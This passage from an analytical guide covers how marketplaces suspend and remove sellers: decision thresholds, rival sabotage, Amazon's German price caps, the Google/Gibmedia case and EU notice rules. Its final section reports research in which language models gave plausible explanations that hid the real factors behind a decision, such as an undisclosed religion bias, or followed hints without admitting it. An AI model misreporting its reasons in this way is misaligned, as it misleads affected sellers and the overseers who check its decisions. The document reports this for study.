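A second check can also help if it uses different evidence, such as a test purchase. Suppose it also flags 90% of the guilty sellers and 5% of the honest ones. That leaves 8,550 guilty and 990 honest sellers, so about 90% of those who fail both checks are guilty.

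Running the detector more often adds wrongful flags. If it checks every seller monthly and its mistakes fall on different sellers each time, it will flag more than a fifth of honest sellers at least once in a year.

### How sure the company must be

A company can use the test based on *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide which safeguards are worth adding, but it needs a different calculation to decide how strong the evidence must be before it removes a seller.

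Let p be the probability that the seller is guilty. C(wrongful) is the cost of removing an innocent seller, and C(missed) is the harm a guilty one does if the company leaves it in place. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrongful), and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C(missed). Removal is better when

p × C(missed) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful)

which is the same as

p > C(wrongful) / (C(wrongful) + C(missed)).

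If a wrongful removal costs £20,000 and a missed violation costs £5,000, the threshold for removal is a probability of guilt of 20,000 / 25,000, or 0.8. The flagged sellers in the example average only 0.32. Closing all their accounts would cost honest sellers £396 million and prevent £47.5 million of harm.

The same reasoning gave a threshold of 9% for refusing a new applicant in the earlier example. The threshold for suspending or removing an established seller should be much higher because the seller has stock, staff and reviews to lose.

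If a fast appeal cuts the cost of a wrongful removal to £5,000, the threshold falls to 0.5, so the company can act on weaker evidence. But this works only if honest sellers use the appeal and win. If half of them never get their accounts back, the average cost is £12,500 and the threshold is 0.71. A company should therefore measure how quickly honest sellers get their accounts back before it lowers its threshold.

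### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. To check, the company can investigate a random sample of sellers with scores near 0.8. If only half are guilty, it should treat a score of 0.8 as a probability of 0.5.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the marketplace counts. If it counted only its own, say £1,500 in commission for each wrongful closure and £5,000 in refunds for each missed fraudster, it would set the threshold at 23% and close all 29,300 flagged accounts.

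The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed by mistakes. Among sellers removed at a probability of exactly 0.8, one in five is innocent, and the money buyers save doesn't compensate that seller. The total cost is the same whether the mistakes are spread evenly or fall mostly on new sellers from one country, so a company should check for such patterns separately.

It also treats the choice as final, although the company can often learn more before deciding. Asking a seller for an invoice costs a few pounds, and a phone call to the wholesaler may settle the case.

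The most dangerous thing to overlook when setting a threshold is that other people can change the evidence. A competitor that learns complaints lead to removals has a reason to file them.

### False complaints from rivals

Suppose a counterfeiter is five times as likely as an honest seller to receive a counterfeit complaint. If 1% of sellers are counterfeiters, one complaint raises the probability of guilt to about 5%. If the detector treats every complaint as independent, two raise it to 20%, three to 56% and four to 86%, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But if one rival controls all four buyer accounts, the four complaints are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability is still at most 5%. The rival pays for four orders and may get most of the money back in refunds.

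The British merchant whose account Amazon suspended in the summer of 2026 described an attack like this in a forum post that PPC Land dates to about late July. The merchant said a competitor with higher prices was behind the buyers who complained of counterfeits. Their orders went to many addresses, and the merchant suspects the competitor was sending the goods on to its own customers. If so, the competitor recovered part of the cost of the attack.

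After Amazon restored the listing, the same accounts reportedly placed more orders and cancelled them within hours. The buyers could still leave one-star feedback on the cancelled orders, and some called the merchant a scammer. Amazon then suspended the whole account and told the merchant to wait 72 hours for the suspension to end. When the merchant wrote the post about 48 hours into the suspension, Amazon's British managers had held the merchant's evidence about the buyers for around five days without replying.

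A real counterfeiter could tell the same story, so Amazon could not just take the merchant's word. If Amazon's representative was right that the merchant lacked a brand owner's permission, the complaints may have drawn attention to a real breach. PPC Land also found an older thread on the forum about a competitor's fake reviews, but a few threads are too few to establish how common such attacks are.

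If the complaints did cause the suspension, Amazon gave the second set too much weight. The seller had already answered the counterfeiting allegation with invoices, and new complaints from the same accounts added almost no evidence. A marketplace should record why it cleared a seller and start the next investigation from that result.

The marketplace can also look for links between complainants, such as shared payment cards, devices or delivery addresses, and count linked accounts as one. Feedback on a cancelled order should not count as evidence about a product the buyer never received. Before closing an account for counterfeiting, the marketplace can buy the product and have an expert examine it. A rival can't fake that evidence, and a £30 test purchase costs far less than a £20,000 mistake. The examination would not show whether the seller has the brand owner's permission, so the marketplace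 should ask separately for a document proving it.

The investigator also needs access to information about the buyers, because any evidence of sabotage would be there. Amazon's forum representative mostly lacked this access. Amazon's rules may make false ratings harder to challenge. In July 2025, Amazon announced that buyers could rate sellers without writing a comment, and it closed the standard appeal route for ratings without text.

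### Choosing a milder measure

A company that isn't sure whether a seller is guilty can limit the possible damage while it finds out. The table uses invented figures for a suspected fraudster. The last column gives the probability of guilt above which each measure becomes the best choice.

| Measure | Cost to an honest seller | Harm prevented if the seller is guilty | Best choice above |
|---|---|---|---|
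| Warning | £10 | £200 | 5% |
| Demotion for a week | £150 | £1,000 | 15% |
| Hold on money from disputed orders | £400 | £2,000 | 20% |
| Suspension for five days | £1,500 | £3,500 | 42% |
| Closure | £20,000 | £5,000 | 92.5% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a measure with the next milder one. A suspension costs an honest seller £1,100 more than a hold and prevents £1,500 more harm by a guilty one. Suspension is therefore better than a hold when the probability that the seller is guilty exceeds 1,100 / (1,100 + 1,500), or about 42%.

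At a probability of 32%, the flagged sellers should face a hold. Holding all 29,300 would prevent £19 million of harm and cost honest sellers about £7.9 million.

The threshold for closure has risen from 80% to 92.5% because the company can now suspend an account instead of having to either close it or do nothing. Suspension prevents most of the harm, so closure is justified only once an investigation has removed nearly all doubt.

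The right measure also depends on the suspected violation. A warning works well for a missing safety label, but it may prompt a fraudster to withdraw the money and disappear. A hold protects buyers from a seller who never ships anything, but not from one who sells dangerous toys. Demotion puts fewer buyers at risk but doesn't protect those who still find the offer, and the seller may not notice it. A suspension needs an end date, because an indefinite suspension in effect closes the seller's account without anyone having justified closing it.

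Immediate removal is justified when waiting could cause serious, irreversible harm that a milder measure would not prevent. Suppose customers report that a phone charger catches fire. If leaving it on sale could cause £500,000 of harm and a wrongful week-long removal would cost the seller £2,000, the threshold for removal is a 0.4% chance that the charger is dangerous. The marketplace should remove the charger on the first credible report and leave the seller's other products alone. Since a rival could exploit such a low threshold, the marketplace should also have a charger tested within days and relist the product if it is safe.

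Urgency rarely justifies closing an account, because a suspension stops sales just as quickly. Even if a fraudster is emptying the account, suspending it and holding payments will stop the withdrawals. Immediate closure makes sense mainly when a law or court requires it, or when the facts are already beyond dispute, such as when a seller the marketplace has banned for fraud returns under a false name.

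### Amazon's price caps in Germany

In fraud cases, the marketplace is unsure what the seller has done. When a marketplace limits prices, it can see exactly what the seller charges, but the seller may not know the limit. The German competition authority began investigating Amazon's price limits in November 2022 and issued its prohibition on 5 February 2026.

More than 200,000 outside sellers trade on amazon.de, according to PPC Land (2026). They compete there with Amazon's own shop, which makes about 40% of the sales. Amazon's models calculated the price caps from current and past prices on the marketplace, along with prices from other retailers. Linklaters describes three checks:

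| Amazon's classification | What triggered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | The price was far above Amazon's cap | Amazon removed the offer |
| Price too high | The price was above the cap | The offer lost the Buy Box |
| Price not competitive | The price with delivery was above the lowest price at an outside competitor | The offer lost the Buy Box, and Amazon suggested a lower price |

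If every seller of a product failed these checks, the page might show no Buy Box at all.

In the examples in Amazon's *How pricing mechanisms help customers find great deals and benefit selling partners*, the company temporarily removes an offer if the seller raises the price of a €30 fan to €150 during a heatwave. A backpack priced at €225 is unlikely to get the Buy Box if it typically costs €150, as is a television priced at €750 if other retailers charge €700. The example of a pricing error is a phone listed at €8.99 instead of €899, and Amazon pauses that offer until the seller confirms the price. This check protects the seller, but the errors in the authority's account were prices that were too high.

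The television costs €750, only 7% more than the €700 price elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* gives an average net profit margin of 12.5% for most products on the German marketplace, which would be about €94 on this television. Matching the lower price would use up roughly half of that profit, and a seller with a 5% margin would lose money on each sale.

The authority found that sellers could not predict these restrictions from Amazon's terms. Amazon disclosed there that an offer might lose its position, but did not explain how it calculated the caps or which prices would lead to removal instead of the loss of the Buy Box. It sent affected sellers messages asking them to change their prices, which could help them correct a current price. But a seller deciding whether to buy 500 televisions at €680 each for next month still could not tell whether the cap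 would then be, say, €750 or €700.

The authority also objected that Amazon was influencing the prices of its own competitors. Caps that didn't cover a seller's costs could drive small firms off the marketplace. If Amazon's marketplace immediately matched every discount at another online shop, those discounts would win that shop few customers. In the authority's view, Amazon could encourage lower prices by reducing its fees.

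The decision allows price controls only in exceptional cases, such as price gouging. Even then, Amazon can't take away the Buy Box on price alone but must also consider factors such as stock and delivery speed. It also can't remove the Buy Box from a page just because every seller's price is above what it expected. Amazon must explain in its terms how the controls work, how often the caps change, the penalties and the size of any safety margin. It must tell each affected seller which product it restricted, when and for how long, the price that triggered the restriction, and the cap.

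Amazon must also give up about €59 million in estimated profit from the illegal conduct. This is a recovery of profit, not a fine, under a power that legislators strengthened in 2023. The law presumes a profit of at least 1% of the related German turnover. Chambers' *Dawn of disgorgement* criticises the authority for not explaining how it calculated the sum. The amount covers only part of the profit, so the authority may demand more later.

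Amazon responded that it would be the only retailer in Germany forced to promote uncompetitive prices, and that this would mislead customers who expect the featured offer to be good value. It said that sellers set their own prices and that the same policies apply to all offers. It also argued that the decision conflicts with EU competition law and would subject sellers to different rules in different countries.

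Amazon also points out that most customers who compare all the offers choose the featured one. This is weak evidence that Amazon features the right offer, because a prominent position may itself attract buyers.

Beard, Ford and Stern (2026), in *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, make a more formal case for the policy. Their model, published by an American think tank, has efficient sellers with low costs and inefficient sellers with high costs. Most shoppers respond to price, but a few buy a fixed quantity at any price up to their limit. The inefficient sellers can survive only by serving those few. Moving one such shopper to an efficient seller changes the total benefit to buyers and sellers by

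r × [c − P / (n + 1)].

Here r is the number of items the shopper buys, c is the inefficient seller's extra cost per item, P is the amount by which the efficient sellers' price exceeds their costs, and n is the number of efficient sellers. The subtraction reflects a small price rise for everyone else, because the efficient sellers now face more demand. If c is €50, P is €40 and there are four efficient sellers, the gain is €42 per item. The gain is always positive because the model assumes c is greater than P.

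This is a good argument for showing cheaper offers first. However, the model assumes that the expensive seller is inefficient, but it may charge more because it delivers faster. The model also leaves out competition from other online shops, where the authority expected much of the harm, and it does not show why Amazon would need to keep its caps secret.

Disclosing the caps carries some risk, because a seller who charges €700 and learns that the cap is €750 might raise its price to €749. The authority's approach limits this risk by requiring Amazon to reveal a product's cap only to a seller whose offer it has restricted. Constant changes to the caps are also hard to avoid. Wolters Kluwer describes one large seller in Germany that makes almost a million price changes a day across 44,000 products, so a cap fixed for a month would soon be out of date.

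The authority gave Amazon three months to propose a solution and nine months to stop using the existing controls. The nine months would have ended in early November 2026, but PPC Land reported that requesting summary court proceedings would suspend Amazon's duty to comply. After the decision, Amazon said it would run its store as usual while preparing its appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*).

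## Giving notice and a statement of reasons

EU law gives marketplace sellers a more general right to the kind of information that Germany's order on price caps would require Amazon to provide. A platform must publish its grounds for restricting businesses before it relies on them, and when it restricts a business, it must normally give that business a statement of reasons.

### Rules that sellers can read in advance

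Under Article 3 of the European Union's P2B Regulation, a platform's terms must state in plain language when the platform may restrict, suspend or end its service to a business. According to the preamble, terms that are vague or lack detail on important commercial issues do not count as plain. A term that breaks Article 3 is void. A marketplace that removes sellers for "unsuitable conduct" without explaining the phrase may therefore have no valid ground for removing them.

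A platform must give sellers at least 15 days' notice of a change to its terms, and more if they need time to adapt their products or software. Sellers can end the contract during the notice period. The platform can skip the notice only if the law requires it to make the change sooner, or if it faces an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud, malware or a data breach.

A seller who lists a new product during the 15-day notice period automatically gives up the rest of it, and may not realise this. A shop whose software uploads new products every night would lose its notice on the first night, perhaps before anyone there had read the message. The rule doesn't apply if sellers need longer than 15 days to make major technical changes. A marketplace can avoid the problem by giving every seller the full period anyway.

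A company that uses an AI agent also has to decide when a new prompt amounts to a new rule. Suppose the old prompt tells the agent to remove toys without a safety certificate, and the new one tells it to remove toys whose certificate is more than two years old. Sellers with older certificates would be breaking a rule they had never seen, so the company should change its terms first. If the company changes the prompt only because the agent was misreading valid certificates, the rule stays the same and sellers need no notice.

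### Google's suspension of Gibmedia

A French case that began before the P2B Regulation existed shows what happens when a rule is unclear. Gibmedia published websites with weather forecasts, company data and telephone directories, and charged for some of these services. It advertised them through Google Ads, where businesses bid for places beside the search results. Google suspended its sites or its account several times, and permanently in 2015. Gibmedia complained to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, that Google had acted without notice and for reasons that were not objective.

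One of Google's rules prohibited "charging users a fee for products or services that are normally free". But Météo-France, France's national weather service, offers both free forecasts and a paid subscription, so a publisher could not easily tell whether forecasts were "normally free". Google also changed its own view of whether a pay-per-use telephone directory site complied with the rule. It considered the site compliant in September 2014 but suspended it in January 2015, although the site's business model had not changed.

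Google also applied its rules unevenly. It suspended Gibmedia's directory sites but kept running advertisements for similar sites owned by Gibmedia's sister company. Its sales staff helped another directory business, Amadeus, write advertisements and edit its home page until the end of 2017, and Google suspended the Amadeus site in January 2018.

In December 2019 France's competition authority fined Google, which handled more than 90% of searches in the country, €150 million for abusing its dominant position. Reuters' *France fines Google 150 million euros for opaque advertising rules* (2019) quotes the authority's head, Isabelle de Silva, as saying that Google had "a power of life or death over some small businesses". The authority described Google's conduct as "at best negligence, at worst opportunism", but it did not find a deliberate plan to harm competition, and it accepted that Google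 had a legitimate aim in protecting consumers.

The authority also ordered Google to adopt a new procedure for suspensions. Google could suspend an advertiser immediately only for a serious breach included in a published, complete list, or after three breaches of the same rule within two years. When it did, it had to tell the advertiser which rules it found they had broken. For any other breach, it had to send a warning a week before the suspension and give the advertiser enough time to reply or fix the problem. Google also had to notify each advertiser individually two months before changing the rules that protect consumers.

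Google appealed, arguing in part that a complete list would stop it from reacting immediately to a new kind of harmful advertiser. The Cour d'appel de Paris, in its *Arrêt du 7 avril 2022* (2022), accepted that this could happen but considered it exceptional, and noted that Google had not documented any such case. The court upheld the fine and the suspension procedure but cleared Google's French subsidiary. The orders expired on 1 January 2025.

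The court removed two other orders, one requiring Google to set up a tool for consumers to report advertisers, and one requiring a yearly report on the French sites it suspended and the rules they had broken. Google argued that the yearly report would be an enormous task, since it suspended more than a million advertisers' accounts a year worldwide. The judges thought clearer rules and procedures would be enough to solve the problem at its source. That is doubtful, because Google had also treated similar advertisers differently, and an outsider can hardly detect this without a record of whom it suspended and why.

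The authority refused to order urgent measures in 2015, and its final decision came more than four years later, too late to be of much use to Gibmedia as an advertiser. An advertiser in the same position today probably could not rely on the P2B Regulation, because it generally excludes online advertising tools.

A company can check whether one of its own rules is as vague as "normally free" by having its agent and two employees decide the same 200 old cases separately. If all three reach the same answer in 195 cases, sellers can probably predict the answer too. If they disagree in 60, the company should rewrite the rule before enforcing it.

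### When the seller must hear

Article 4 of the P2B Regulation sets most of the deadlines for telling a business about a decision. The table also includes the notice period for new terms.

| What the platform does | When it must tell the business |
|---|---|
| Changes its terms | At least 15 days before the change |
| Demotes, hides or removes an offer | Before the measure takes effect or at the same time |
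| Suspends an account | Before the suspension takes effect or at the same time |
| Closes an account | At least 30 days before the closure |
| Closes an account under an exception to the 30 days | Without undue delay |

If a marketplace notifies a seller on 1 June that it will close the seller's account, it can't close the account before 1 July. The seller can use that time to contest the decision, move its stock or find another marketplace. When a platform reverses a decision, it must reinstate the business without undue delay and restore the business's access to its data.

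The statement has to reach the seller in a form the seller can keep and the platform can't alter later, such as an email. A banner in the seller's account that disappears after a week would not be enough.

The preamble lists demotion among the restrictions that require a statement of reasons. A marketplace that moves a seller's kettle down the results as a penalty must therefore give the seller an explanation. It presumably doesn't have to explain a drop caused by a competitor's price cut, since it has not made a decision about that seller.

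The wording is less clear about account suspensions. Article 4 mentions suspending individual goods or services and terminating the whole service, but not temporarily suspending the whole service. The sensible reading is that suspending an account suspends every offer in it, so the seller must get reasons immediately. An indefinite suspension that the marketplace has no plan to review should count as a closure and require 30 days' notice.

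The 30-day notice period has three exceptions. A law may require the platform to close the account sooner, national law may allow it to end the contract immediately for a compelling reason, or the platform may be able to show that the business repeatedly broke the platform's terms. The preamble mentions fraud, counterfeiting and unsafe products as situations in which one of these exceptions may apply, but fraud is not an exception in itself. A marketplace that suspects a seller of fraud for the first time will usually need to rely on national contract law.

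For repeated breaches, the Regulation even lets the platform close the account without a statement of reasons. This is harsh, because the seller may want to dispute the earlier breaches. An agent could also misuse the exception by counting three automated warnings as three proven breaches. The French order on Google was more careful, because a breach that an advertiser had appealed counted only if Google had confirmed it.

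### What the statement must contain

The P2B Regulation requires the platform to cite the specific facts behind its decision and the ground for it in the platform's terms. If a complaint led to the decision, the facts include what the complaint alleged. Article 17 of the DSA has a longer list of requirements for hosting services.

| | P2B Regulation, Article 4 | DSA, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Restriction, suspension or termination, whether or not the business broke a rule | Measures against illegal material or breaches of terms, including holds on payments |
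| Latest time | When the measure takes effect; 30 days earlier for a closure | When the measure takes effect |
| Facts | The specific facts, including the contents of complaints | The facts, and where relevant whether they came from a complaint or the service's own investigation |
| Rule | The ground in the terms | The law or term, and why the material breaks it |
| Automation | Not required | Any use of automated means to detect the material or take the decision |
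| Scope | Not required | The type of measure and, where relevant, its duration and the countries affected |
| Appeal | Not required in the statement, but the terms must explain how to complain | The ways to challenge the decision, inside the company and outside it |
| Main cases without a statement | A law forbids it, or repeated breaches led to closure | The service has no electronic contact details, the material is deceptive high-volume commercial content, or an authority ordered the measure |

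When both laws apply, a marketplace can send one statement that meets the stricter requirement in each row. If it closes a seller's account for repeated breaches, it should therefore normally give the seller reasons under the DSA, even though the P2B Regulation does not require them.

Knowing whether the decision was automated helps the seller decide how to respond. If software misread an invoice and nobody has looked at it, a short message pointing to the right line may be enough. If an employee has already spent an hour checking the invoice, the seller will need new evidence. A sole trader may also learn from the notice that Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

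### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose a marketplace's agent removes a wooden train set because the safety certificate is for a different model. The seller has 60 offers on the site and receives this message:

> We have removed one of your listings because it violates our product safety policy. We take our customers' safety seriously. Please read our policies carefully before you list this item again.

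The seller doesn't know which of the 60 offers has gone or what is wrong with it. It might order a new laboratory test for the wrong toy, or list the train set again and receive a second warning. A better notice of the same removal would be:

> On 3 March at 10.15 we removed your offer "Oak train set, 24 pieces" (number 48213) in all EU countries. Your other offers are still on sale. The safety certificate you uploaded on 12 January is for model T20, but the box in your photographs is marked T24. We found this in a routine check. Nobody had complained about the product. Section 6.2 of our terms requires a certificate for the exact model on sale, and yours does not mention T24. Our software found the difference and removed the offer. No employee has checked the decision. The offer will stay off sale until you send us a certificate for T24 or correct the photographs. We will check your reply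 within one working day. If you think we are wrong, you can appeal free of charge through your account within six months, and an employee will review the decision. You can also go to an outside dispute body or to court. The links below explain how.

The seller can now see that it photographed an old box, and can replace the picture the same afternoon. If a complaint had led to the removal, the notice should also state what the complainant alleged, for example that a wheel came off and a child put it in their mouth. The notice can normally leave out the complainant's name. A seller who suspects that a rival made the complaint could then at least answer the allegation.

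A detailed notice need not take much more work to send. The agent has already compared the model numbers, so ordinary code can copy them into a template along with the offer, the rule and the date. The company should not use a language model to write the explanation afterwards, because the model may give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

Good notices may also save money. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 offers a month, and 300 sellers write to ask what they did wrong. If each reply takes ten minutes, staff spend 50 hours replying. If clearer notices reduce the number of questions to 60, staff spend ten hours.

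### Warning a suspected fraudster

Early notice is most dangerous when a seller takes payment for goods it never intends to send, because the seller can use 30 days' notice to collect more orders and withdraw the money. Without notice, though, an honest seller may lose a month's income because a courier's tracking system failed.

The next table compares four ways to handle 100 suspected sellers, 70 honest and 30 fraudulent. The figures are invented. The last row uses the earlier example of a seller who loses £300 a day and another £3,000 after reinstatement, here with a 21-day closure.

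| Response | Loss to each honest seller | Loss to the buyers of each fraudster | Total for 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 30 days' notice and change nothing else | £0 | £6,000 | £180,000 |
| Keep the offers on sale but hold payments until delivery | £400 | £500 | £43,000 |
| Suspend the account and decide within five days | £1,500 | £0 | £105,000 |
| Close the account and explain afterwards | £9,300 | £0 | £651,000 |

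Holding payments does the least harm here because the marketplace can refund buyers whose goods never arrive. The honest sellers keep their orders and search position. They mainly have to wait for their money, which the marketplace can release as couriers confirm each delivery.

If the guilty sellers were counterfeiters, who do deliver something, and each could still do £5,000 of harm during the hold, the total would rise to £178,000 and the five-day suspension would be the better choice. But the suspension is cheap only if the marketplace meets its deadline, because after 15 days the honest sellers would have lost £315,000.

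Suspending a seller first also removes most of the conflict with the 30-day rule. Article 4 allows a marketplace to suspend offers when it gives reasons. If the review confirms the fraud, the marketplace can send notice of closure and keep the account suspended during the 30 days. The fraudster then can't use the notice period to cheat more buyers, but can still contest the closure. An honest seller should be able to sell again after the review.

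Closing accounts first and explaining afterwards makes the most sense when a network of fake accounts posts 50,000 fraudulent offers overnight. The DSA makes an exception for deceptive commercial content on that scale, partly because individual explanations would mostly help the network adapt.

A marketplace's notice should describe the evidence against the seller but not the method that found it. For example, it can state that the tracking numbers for 14 listed orders belong to parcels delivered to other addresses. This lets an honest seller ask the courier what went wrong without telling a guilty one anything new. As with its ranking rules, the marketplace can keep details of its fraud checks private, such as how many mismatches start an investigation.

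### French and Italian enforcement

France has used the P2B Regulation against some of the largest platforms. In December 2021 its consumer and competition directorate, the DGCCRF, ordered Amazon to change several terms for sellers within three months. Amazon faced a penalty of €90,000 for each day it failed to comply after that, for up to 183 days, or about €16.5 million at most.

Amazon challenged the order in March 2022, arguing among other things that French officials had no power to investigate a company based in Luxembourg. The Tribunal administratif de Paris rejected that argument in *Société Amazon EU SARL* (2025). The officials had made their enquiries by email without leaving France, and the Regulation protected Amazon's sellers throughout the EU. The judgment came more than three years after the challenge, which is a long time for a seller to wait to learn whether a term is lawful.

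In July 2025 the DGCCRF issued a similar order to Booking.com, whose terms affect many French hotels. The law firm BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* lists breaches of the rules on clear terms, ranking and notice of changes, and of the duty to give reasons for suspending or closing an account. Booking.com faced a penalty of up to €69.35 million if it did not comply by 31 January 2026. It made 44 changes to its terms, which took effect two days before the deadline.

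The DGCCRF (2026) gave Agoda, another hotel booking site, until 9 October 2026 to correct its terms or face a penalty of up to €5.1 million. In its notice, the agency emphasises clear terms, ranking, complaints and the cost of mediation. It also points out that French commercial law forbids a platform from imposing seriously unbalanced terms on hotels, a rule the P2B Regulation does not contain.

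In November 2025 Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, ruled against a much smaller platform, the Austrian marketplace Refurbed. Refurbed had described its ranking criteria only after it began using them, and had been late to name mediators and explain sellers' access to data. AGCOM issued a warning for these failures, although Refurbed had since corrected its terms. AGCOM took the complaints system more seriously because Refurbed had not properly explained how to use it or published the required figures on complaints. It gave Refurbed 30 days to submit a plan and 120 days to carry it out.

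BDK Advokati describes the Regulation as dormant for most of its existence and reports that the European Commission considers the number of formal complaints surprisingly low. But Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, which oppose its full repeal, report that complaints are increasing as more businesses learn about their rights. Both may be right, since complaints can increase and still be few. The Booking.com case suggests that one well-prepared order with a large penalty can change the terms for thousands of businesses that never complained.

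These orders mostly concern platforms' standard terms. A marketplace could have compliant terms and still send every seller the same vague sentence, so a regulator also needs to read the notices.

### The DSA Transparency Database

Regulators and researchers can start with the Transparency Database, the European Commission's public collection of DSA statements of reasons. All online platforms except small ones must submit their statements to it, with personal data removed. Each entry records the type of measure, the ground for it, whether software detected the material, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

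Anyone comparing how much marketplaces rely on software to make decisions should count account closures, suspensions and removals of single offers separately. Suppose a marketplace's software deletes a million duplicate offers in a month, while employees decide on 500 account closures. Software has then made 99.95% of the decisions. If it decided on the closures too, its share would rise only to 100%, although the change would matter a great deal to the 500 sellers.

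"Partly automated" can also describe anything from a thorough investigation by a person to a single click. As in the Uber drivers' case, an investigator would need the company's internal records to tell which took place.

The database is more useful for finding vague notices. If a marketplace gives identical facts for 10,000 counterfeit removals, it has probably not told those sellers what was wrong with their particular goods. The marketplace may have sent them more detail than it published, especially if the detail included personal data. To find out, a regulator can ask for the original messages in a random sample of 100 cases and check whether each message identifies the offer, the evidence and the rule.

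## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

A notice can identify the offer, the evidence and the rule and still give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Suppose a marketplace's agent delists an electric blanket and says its safety report is out of date. That may be true, but if the agent leaves 50 other blankets with equally old reports on sale, something else probably led it to remove this one, and the seller can't respond to a reason it hasn't been given.

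### Why a fluent reason can be wrong

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for removing a blanket looks like, so it can give one whether or not that reason affected the decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models decide about a social media post, then asked them in a later message for a short explanation with exact quotations from the policy. The quotations show that the rule exists, but the explanation can't have caused the decision because it was written afterwards.

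Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but so can facts it never mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors relate.

A faithful reason may still be a bad one. If an agent removed the blanket because the seller's name looked foreign, the marketplace could learn this from a faithful explanation and fix the agent.

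### What tests of recent models have found

The experiment closest to a marketplace's decisions concerns loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed the decision without appearing in the model's reasoning. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, and its stated reason was the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, and its stated reason was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed those same debts.

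Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In a similar test on hiring, most of the hidden effects were between 3 and 5 points. These effects are small, but if a marketplace making 10,000 decisions had a 3.7-point bias, it would decide 370 more of them in one group's favour. The models also often cited the factors being tested, so their reasoning was still useful.

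Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as heart disease and employees likely to resign. Five other models saw the decision in the first case and predicted the decision in the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers then calculated

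gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation removes a quarter of the mistakes (0.05 / 0.20), so the gain is 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. Explanations from other models that had made the same decision helped less, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own criteria.

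But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. For the three models named above, 6% to 8% of explanations were this misleading. If the same rate applied to a marketplace's notices, 60 to 80 of every 1,000 sellers would get a highly misleading explanation.

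Other researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint admits it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models this way in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A marketplace that copies the final answer into its notices may therefore leave out an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

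By 2023, researchers using hint tests had found that models followed cues they never mentioned. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025, and Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also found that unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more trustworthy.

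*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) warns against relying on hint tests alone. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test counted as faithful on other measures. A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning without the model mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of the percentages from hint tests, but a seller still can't reply to an influence that the notice leaves out.

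### Acting only on separate findings

A marketplace can make sure that it acts only on the reasons it states by dividing the work as in the lamp ranking, where the model extracted facts and ordinary code decided the order. Instead of asking a model whether to delist the blanket, it asks a separate question for each rule:

- What is the date of the safety report?
- Does the report name the model on sale?
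- Has a verified buyer reported smoke, fire or overheating?

The model answers each question and identifies the document or sentence that supports the answer. Ordinary code then delists the blanket if, for example, the report is more than three years old. The code can copy that finding into the notice. Other facts can affect the decision only by changing one of the answers.

That exception matters because the model might misread a date, or take a seller's poor English as a sign that a report is forged. The marketplace should ask the model about facts where it can, and show it only the documents it needs for each question.

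*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests whether models can do this kind of work. It splits content policies into individual rules and checks whether a model can connect the evidence to the right rule, work out how rules interact and recognise when it has too little evidence to decide. The models it tested still made mistakes, so a company should measure the accuracy of each finding and of the final decision.

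In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) applied a similar design to sellers' appeals on a large e-commerce platform. Li and Huang work at Amazon. The three found that an unconstrained language model may write that a supplier's documents "appear authentic" when nobody has checked them. Their system must link each conclusion to a specific check, and each check to evidence in the file. If an essential check is missing, the system requests more information.

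A language model alone agreed with senior reviewers in 70.8% of cases. Requiring evidence for each check and allowing requests for information raised this to 87.5%, and a fuller system that also drew on past cases reached 95.8%. The study's case counts imply a test set of only about 25 appeals, so the first improvement is roughly four appeals. Part of that gain may come from letting the model request information instead of guessing. The platform began using the full system in January 2026, and it agreed with reviewers in 132 of the first 136 live cases. This agreement doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones, but the links to evidence let someone check each reason.

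This approach works less well for rules that require an overall judgement, such as a ban on misleading listings. If the marketplace splits that rule into ten small questions, it may miss a listing that gives a false impression even though every sentence in it is true. For such rules, the marketplace has to let the model judge the listing as a whole and then test the model's reasons.

### Keeping a record of the decision

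Nobody can test a reason later without knowing what the agent saw. Buyers delete reviews, sellers replace documents and suppliers update their models. For each decision that seriously affects a seller, the marketplace should keep:

- the documents, reviews and data that the agent received, as they were at the time
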